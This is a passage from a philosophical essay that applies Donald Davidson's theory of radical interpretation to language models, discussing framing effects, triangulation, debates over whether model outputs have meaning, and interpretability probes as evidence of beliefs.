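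*FramingQA* (2026) shows another way that wording can affect credence. The study tested nine models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics that had assumptions built into them. The models often answered inconsistently about the same fact, even when their average accuracy was high. Someone who asks why a safe drug is dangerous implies that it is dangerous, and a model that believes this has received new but false information.

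*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether extra information reduces the framing effect. Before choosing between options described as gains or as losses, a model could read up to four of seven cards with further details. In most models, the gap between the two versions was smaller when they could read cards, which suggests that the bare wording had led them to guess at some of the missing facts. But the gap rarely fell within the study's 10-point threshold, and in two models it was larger at higher card limits, so guesses about missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

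### Meaning or incoherence?

The researcher can ask the model about the two sentences together. If the model interprets "Two hundred people will be saved" and "Four hundred people will die" as having the same meaning, its credence that one is true and the other false should be 0. If it gives some credence to 200 people being saved without 400 dying, it isn't treating the sentences as equivalent. She can then add "exactly" to both sentences. If the gap in the ranking disappears, it probably arose because the model read the numbers as "at least" that many.

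If the model assigns probability 1 to the sentences having the same truth value and still ranks them far apart, it is incoherent by its own standard. Davidson thought this was the only kind of irrationality an interpreter could clearly establish. He argued in *Problems of Rationality* that no belief is irrational in itself, however absurd it seems to others, because irrationality is a conflict with the agent's own beliefs and principles.

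A difference in meaning should also show up wherever the words are used. If a model's "biscuit" and "cookie" mean different things, it should rank "The school gives each child a biscuit" and "The school gives each child a cookie" differently, and tell a baker to use different recipes. An incoherent preference, by contrast, may appear in only one sentence. The researcher also needs to repeat each question, as the clinical study did, because if the answer changes when the wording is the same, the change can't be due to a difference in meaning.

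A third possibility is that the answers come from several points of view. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) models a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. If one wording tends to bring out a doctor's view and the other an accountant's, each view may be coherent and use words in the ordinary way. The answers would conflict only because the researcher had combined them, as happened with the farmer and the wedding couple. Smolin and Wilder suggest measuring the agreement between beliefs inferred from a base model, from one conversation and from one persona. If beliefs agree within each persona but not across personas, the researcher should interpret the personas separately.

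### How charity can hide incoherence

When a model ranks two apparently equivalent sentences differently, a charitable interpreter can always treat the model as consistent by assigning the sentences different meanings. If she does this every time, no ranking can show that a model is incoherent.

Davidson describes a similar escape in a conversation about renting a house. A large house costs $1,000 a month, a medium one $800 and a small one $600. You prefer the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because the rent differs by only $200 each time. But you prefer the small house to the large one, because $400 is a big difference. When Davidson objects that your preferences are circular, you reply that you prefer the small house to the large one only when the medium one isn't available. In effect, you have divided the small house into two options, one for each set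 of alternatives. If you are always allowed to divide options this finely, your preferences can never be circular.

An interpreter with 500 outcomes in five wordings each could remove every conflict between wordings by treating them as 2,500 sentences with different meanings. But then she couldn't use the model's answer to one wording to predict its answer to another.

Davidson's theory of meaning limits this freedom because it builds the meanings of sentences from a finite stock of words. If the interpreter gives "saved" a special meaning in one awkward sentence, they must either use that meaning in "The surgeon saved him" too or add another entry for the word. Each new meaning leads to predictions about other sentences, and the interpreter has to give it up if too many of those predictions fail.

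This constraint can't help the interpreter find the logical words, because she can apply it only after she has found them. If the model's choices vary even slightly when she repeats a question, no word will pass the test for "not" throughout the language. She therefore has to treat some exceptions as noise before she knows what any word means, and the principle of charity doesn't determine how many.

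Davidson once walked by mistake into his neighbour's house in Princeton, which was a mirror image of his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought it was kind of her. When he saw that the furniture had moved, he supposed his wife had rearranged it and perhaps bought some more. He realised where he was only when he noticed that the stairs and the fireplace had changed sides.

An interpreter who explains every odd ranking by a new shade of meaning risks the same kind of mistake. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* set its 10-point threshold in a written analysis plan. Before seeing any rankings, a researcher comparing wordings could also decide how large a gap counts as noise and which further predictions must hold for her to accept a supposed difference in meaning.

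## What must be added to the rankings to give the sentences meaning?

To find out what any of a speaker's sentences is about, Davidson's interpreter has to see which events change the speaker's preferences between sentences. The preferences alone are not enough to show what the sentences mean.

### Which sentence is about the coffee?

Suppose the man with the coffee pot has two sentences that the interpreter doesn't understand, "Bim" and "Dap". One means that the coffee is ready and the other that the post has come. He thinks they are equally likely and would be equally glad if either were true. If the two sentences are also related in the same way to all his others, swapping their meanings would leave his ranking unchanged, so the interpreter can't work out which is which from any further comparisons between sentences.

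An interpreter can watch which events change a speaker's ranking of sentences. For example, when coffee finishes brewing in front of them both, "Bim" falls in his ranking, while "Dap" stays where it was. She can see that the coffee caused the change without understanding either sentence, so Davidson could count such events as evidence.

Real languages contain few perfect twins like these, because most sentences have their own pattern of evidence. The smell of coffee supports "Bim" but not "Dap". But this difference helps only if she already knows which sentence is about the smell, so at some point she must connect a sentence with something she can observe.

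Charity helps her with values as well as beliefs. *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, another essay in *Problems of Rationality*, adds a presumption that similar causes lead interpreter and speaker to similar evaluations. Suppose the pot scalds the man and a sentence's credence jumps at that moment. If she takes the sentence to mean that his hand hurts, she should expect it to rank well below its negation, and doubt her interpretation if it ranks above. Other evidence often overrides the presumption, but Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a speaker without it.

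### Two people and a lion

Light bounces off the coffee, strikes the man's eyes and sets off signals in his nerves. Each link in this chain regularly accompanies the rise in his credence, so the interpreter could in principle take "Bim" to be about light or nerve signals. The philosopher Tyler Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson objects that every link is a normal cause. We pick the coffee because we have a word for it and none for the matching pattern of nerve signals, but this assumes the concepts we wanted to explain.

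Davidson's solution needs a second creature. Two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in sight of the other. Each can connect the lion he sees with the other's hiding. If this happens often enough, one of them will hide when he sees the other hide, even if he hasn't seen a lion. The lion is the nearest cause their reactions share, since each person has his own light rays and nerve signals. Davidson called this triangulation because it links each person to both the lion and the other person.

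The second person also makes mistakes possible. Suppose that in poor light one of them reacts to the lion as he usually does to a gazelle. He can check his reaction against his companion's. An octopus that has learned to tell a V from a W has no such check. If it responds to a V as it learned to respond to a W, we may call this an error, but whatever it does fits some rule, and only we think it chose the wrong one. Davidson held that a creature has a concept only if it can grasp that it might be misapplying it. He thought this takes more than hiding from lions together. The two creatures must also have a network of related concepts and be enough alike to group the same things together.

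### What Davidson said about machines

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is the computer. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson has the interrogator question a single object and decide whether it is thinking. Suppose its English is perfect and its answers show knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must have produced the answers, but the thought could be a programmer's. A programmer who knew what the words stood for might have given the machine only rules for combining them. The interrogator could then read its sentences as English even though the machine meant nothing by them.

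Davidson objected that the interrogator in Turing's test sees too little of the object's outward behaviour, unlike some critics who had complained that Turing relied too heavily on it. Davidson thought the interrogator must watch the object respond to things that the interrogator can also observe.

Even that may mislead him. A programmer could give a computer sensors and have it print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Davidson compares this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a person who has only ever met cogs, animals that look exactly like dogs. He says "dog" whenever we would, but his word stands for cogs, so he is wrong when he applies it to a dog. Davidson concludes that meaning requires a history, and that a computer with no experience of dogs can't mean dog by "dog". We can usually guess a person's history by looking at him, but we have to watch a machine long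 enough to see some of its history happen.

In *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), Davidson asks what we could take away from a person and still have something that thinks, and what we would have to add to a computer to make it think. He held that a thinker's origin and material don't matter, but its history does. If the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips, Davidson would still have believed that Dennett had thoughts. But if lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and happened to produce an exact physical copy of Davidson, he held that the copy would have no thoughts, even though it would seem to recognise his friends.

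This conclusion fits badly with his own method. An interpreter who recorded the copy's preferences and the events that caused them would interpret it as successfully as she would have interpreted Davidson. When he requires a history, he therefore goes beyond the evidence he describes in the 1980 essay. Someone who accepts the method could reasonably reject this requirement, or hold that the copy would meet it after a few weeks of ordinary life.

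Davidson thought we would have to add a great many other beliefs and desires to a computer. A computer that gives the departure time of an Alitalia flight from Turin doesn't know when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He allowed that programmers could add such information. Current language models already have a great deal of it and can discuss flights, Turin and Tuesdays at length. They have more trouble meeting his demand for causal contact with the things themselves.

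### Text, pictures and actions

If a model receives only text, its ranking changes when someone types that the coffee is ready, not when the coffee finishes brewing. The ranking may change in the same way if the message is false. The message is the nearest cause that the researcher and the model share. If we apply the lion example strictly, the model's sentence is about the typed message.

But people also learn from messages. Someone who reads in a letter that the coffee harvest has failed comes to believe something about coffee, and not about ink. For Davidson, this reader would differ from a text-only model because the reader has encountered coffee before. He didn't require direct contact in every case, since he allowed that we can know a person only through letters. But he thought that nobody understands a language without many connections between its words and direct experience. A text-only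 model has these connections at second hand, through training on the writing of people who drank coffee. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers says it is tricky to decide whether such a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks it can at least represent the structure of the world.

A text-only model and a researcher directly share one part of the world, their conversation. Both can check "Your last message was in French" or "The list has four items" against the same text. The researcher can apply Davidson's causal step to these sentences by sending lists of different lengths and seeing when the model's credence in the second sentence rises. She can also send a list that is easy to miscount and see whether the model corrects itself when she objects. These tests would give her evidence about what the model means by "list"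 and "four", but not about what it means by "coffee".

A model that accepts images can respond to the coffee. If a live camera shows it the pot that the researcher is looking at, the pot causes both their reactions. She can see whether "The coffee is ready" moves in the model's ranking as the pot fills. To check that the sentence is about the pot rather than how the picture looks, she could hold a photograph of a full pot in front of an empty one. If the sentence is about coffee, the model should lower its credence when it detects the edge of the photograph. Davidson thought that people master the difference between appearance and reality when they learn to explain similar errors, such as taking a mirage for an oasis.

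The model's history also includes coffee more directly if it was trained on captioned photographs of coffee. But Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely mention what is absent. Such training may therefore connect the word "coffee" with coffee much better than it teaches the model to use "not", the kind of word Davidson's interpreter needs first.

When an agent can act, the researcher can observe what its preferences cause, as well as what causes them. Suppose a robot can press the button on a coffee machine. If it prefers that "The coffee is ready" be true, and believes that pressing the button will make the sentence true, it should press the button. Once the robot sees a full pot, the sentence should fall in its ranking almost to the level of a tautology, and the robot should stop. If it keeps pressing, the researcher should consider whether the sentence means something else to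 the robot, or whether the robot wants to press the button as an end in itself.

Many agents work on computers, where the shared objects are files, web pages and the results of running a program. When a programming agent runs some tests and three fail, the researcher can run the same tests and see the same failures. The researcher and the agent are less alike than the people hiding from the lion, and Davidson thought big differences in perception and movement would limit communication. But he also treated thinking as a matter of degree. The larger difficulty is that an agent's forced choices may have little to do with its actions. Zhou and Ackerman's models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked high. If the same is true of an agent, watching it act will not help anyone interpret its ranking.

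### Do the words bring their meanings with them?

A researcher may think all this unnecessary, because the model writes English and English words already have meanings. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) develops a version of this idea called bibliotechnism. On this view, language models pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier, because a chain of causes connects it to a page that somebody wrote, and its meaning derives from that author's.

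Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler machines. The first picks single words at random from a collection of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is an accident, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of letters. The second takes a real sentence and replaces the names in it. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves grammatical structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve something more general, intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, but they would produce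 gibberish if trained on gibberish.

If they are right, the researcher can read the model's sentences as English without radical interpretation. That doesn't tell her what the model believes, and according to bibliotechnism it believes nothing. With people, too, knowing what a sentence means may not tell us what the speaker believes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine that Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window. She doesn't know whether the speaker means the animal or the sports equipment, but she reports that someone said a bat was stuck there. Her word "bat" has whichever meaning the original speaker gave it, so she doesn't know what she has reported.

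The researcher can also learn less from inherited meaning when people use a word in different ways. A model's training text may use "biscuit" in both the British and American senses, so the word's history doesn't show which kind of biscuit the model associates with gravy. To find out, she has to look at the model's credences in related sentences. Even when everyone uses a word the same way, inheritance supplies only its meaning, and she still has to work out the model's credences and desirabilities from its preferences, as Jeffrey's theory does.

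New names are another problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it couldn't have inherited this reference if nobody in the training text used it for him.

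Perhaps other people's intentions supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider the raters who help to train the model, its developers, the user and the reader, and think the reader is the most promising candidate. But if a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, even though it would not be a word of English.

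A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can accept this. Like Smolin and Wilder, interpretationists attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to a system according to how well these explain its behaviour. The explanation must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. Lederman and Mahowald count Davidson among the interpretationists, though his demand for a history is stricter than these conditions. So the proposal that was meant to make interpretation unnecessary may still need it, at least for names that the model invents.

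### Can there be meaning without intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' outputs have no meaning, because meaning requires intentions that language models can't have. To show that intentions are required, they change the story about the window. This time Sita sees something stuck there, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, although her listeners could easily find a true reading. They conclude that what she said depends on what she intended.

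Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word. Marks and sounds could mean anything, so a speaker must somehow latch on to one set of conventions. To do this, her concepts of things only have to explain what she says. She doesn't have to think about conventions, which is why children can manage it.

They deny that language models have even these implicit intentions. A model processes tokens, which often don't correspond to words, and turns them into lists of numbers called vectors. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing marks its vectors as standing for language. It is trained to predict tokens, and they say that if it intends anything, it intends to do that. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means.

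The claim about "bat" is true only at the start of the calculation. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adjusts a token's vector using the tokens before it, so "bat" soon has different vectors after "The cave was dark and I saw a" and after "The umpire picked up the". This removes one reason for thinking that the model can't intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

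Other philosophers deny that meaning requires such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that taking part in a community of speakers is enough. If a student reads on a bad website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it, she has said something false about Peano, even though she believes nothing else about him. A model has also picked up "Peano" from people who used it to refer to Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that the student must at least intend to use the name as her source did. If she had liked the sound of "Peano" and given the name to her pet, she would no longer be talking about the mathematician.

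Cappelen and Dever's account does not require the intention. They hold that a name refers to the main source of the information that the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share the name Muhammad. If most of a model's training text containing that name concerns a famous boxer, then the name refers to the boxer even when the model's output gives another Muhammad his credit score. The objection assumes that the model stores everything about the name in one place. If its vectors distinguish the senses of "bat" by context, they may also distinguish people named Muhammad.

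Hattiangadi and Schoubye's discussion of logical words matters more for Davidson's method. Some philosophers think that a model means "and" if it reasons with the word correctly, inferring each part from "A and B" and inferring "A and B" from the two parts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of truth and falsehood. Davidson's test for "not both" also examines only structure. He could answer the objection because he assumed that the speaker's attitude was a preference that sentences be *true*. If a researcher applied the test to another kind of ranking, a word could pass without meaning "not both".

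According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, when we read a chatbot's answer we in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, and we often learn something by doing so. They call the result ersatz meaning. They accept that photocopies have real meaning, but deny that language models resemble photocopiers. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but completely different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from identical pages in the two languages, and nobody infers that photocopies have no meaning. The example shows that meaning doesn't depend only on the machine, which defenders of derived meaning already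 accept.

Davidson would also have questioned the order of their argument. They first ask whether the model has intentions, then use the answer to decide whether its words have meaning. He thought we can't explain meaning by starting from intentions, and he would have wanted someone to try interpreting the model before concluding that it has no intentions.

### Facts about the inside of the model

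In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis replied to Davidson's first account of radical interpretation with a version that gives the interpreter much more evidence. Lewis imagined that we know all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Chalmers contrasts this with Davidson's approach, which restricts the interpreter to behaviour, and proposes a computational version of Lewis's approach for AI. The interpreter starts with a model's structure, weights, internal activity, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its environment. Researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a model if its developers give them access, whereas nobody could know all of Lewis's facts about Karl.

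These facts might decide between descriptions that fit the same ranking. In the example of the mother whose son is taking his driving test, her credence that he passes is 0.5 on one description, while on the other it is 0.69 and she dreads failure more. If she were a neural network, researchers might find a quantity inside her that had the value 0.69 for "He passes" and affected her choices. They could then make her care half as much about everything, without giving her any evidence about the test. If the quantity stayed at 0.69, this would support the second description. But if the quantity were a credence of 0.5 plus a quarter of the sentence's value (0.75), it would fall from 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69 to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.59.

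Researchers have already done experiments like this on something like belief. Chalmers describes how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Othello, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity so that it represented a white tile in place of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers relates such experiments to two ideas about what gives an internal state its content, namely the information it carries about its causes and how the system uses it. He notes that Goldstein and Levinstein have applied theories of both kinds to whether language models have beliefs and desires. Davidson's interpreter looks for the same two things from outside by observing what causes a preference and what the preference leads to.

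Finding a model's desires with a probe would be harder. Researchers train a probe on examples whose truth they know, and they have no comparable list of what a model wants. They also have to understand the examples. They can check an Othello board by looking at the tiles, but when they label English sentences true or false, they assume that the model uses the words as they do.

It can also be unclear whether researchers have found a belief at all. In another experiment that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers gave it the opening "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would probably have thought of it, so the edit may have changed only how the model continues certain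 sentences.

Davidson's more general objection to looking inside, in *Representation and Interpretation*, is that knowing a program explains why a machine turns some marks into others but doesn't show what the marks are about. Chalmers's version partly avoids this objection because it includes the environment. Suppose two models have the same weights, but one learned from people whose oceans contain water and the other from people on another planet whose oceans contain a different liquid that looks the same. Many philosophers would say that "water" refers to different things in the two models. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes a researcher could avoid the question by reading "water" as "the clear liquid around here".

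Even the test on the mother's network relies on charity, because it assumes that her credence follows evidence rather than wishes. If the network were prone to wishful thinking, its real credence might change when it cared less about the result, and researchers would wrongly conclude they had found a mixture. Before calling the quantity a credence, they would have to check it against the network's other choices and the events that change those choices.
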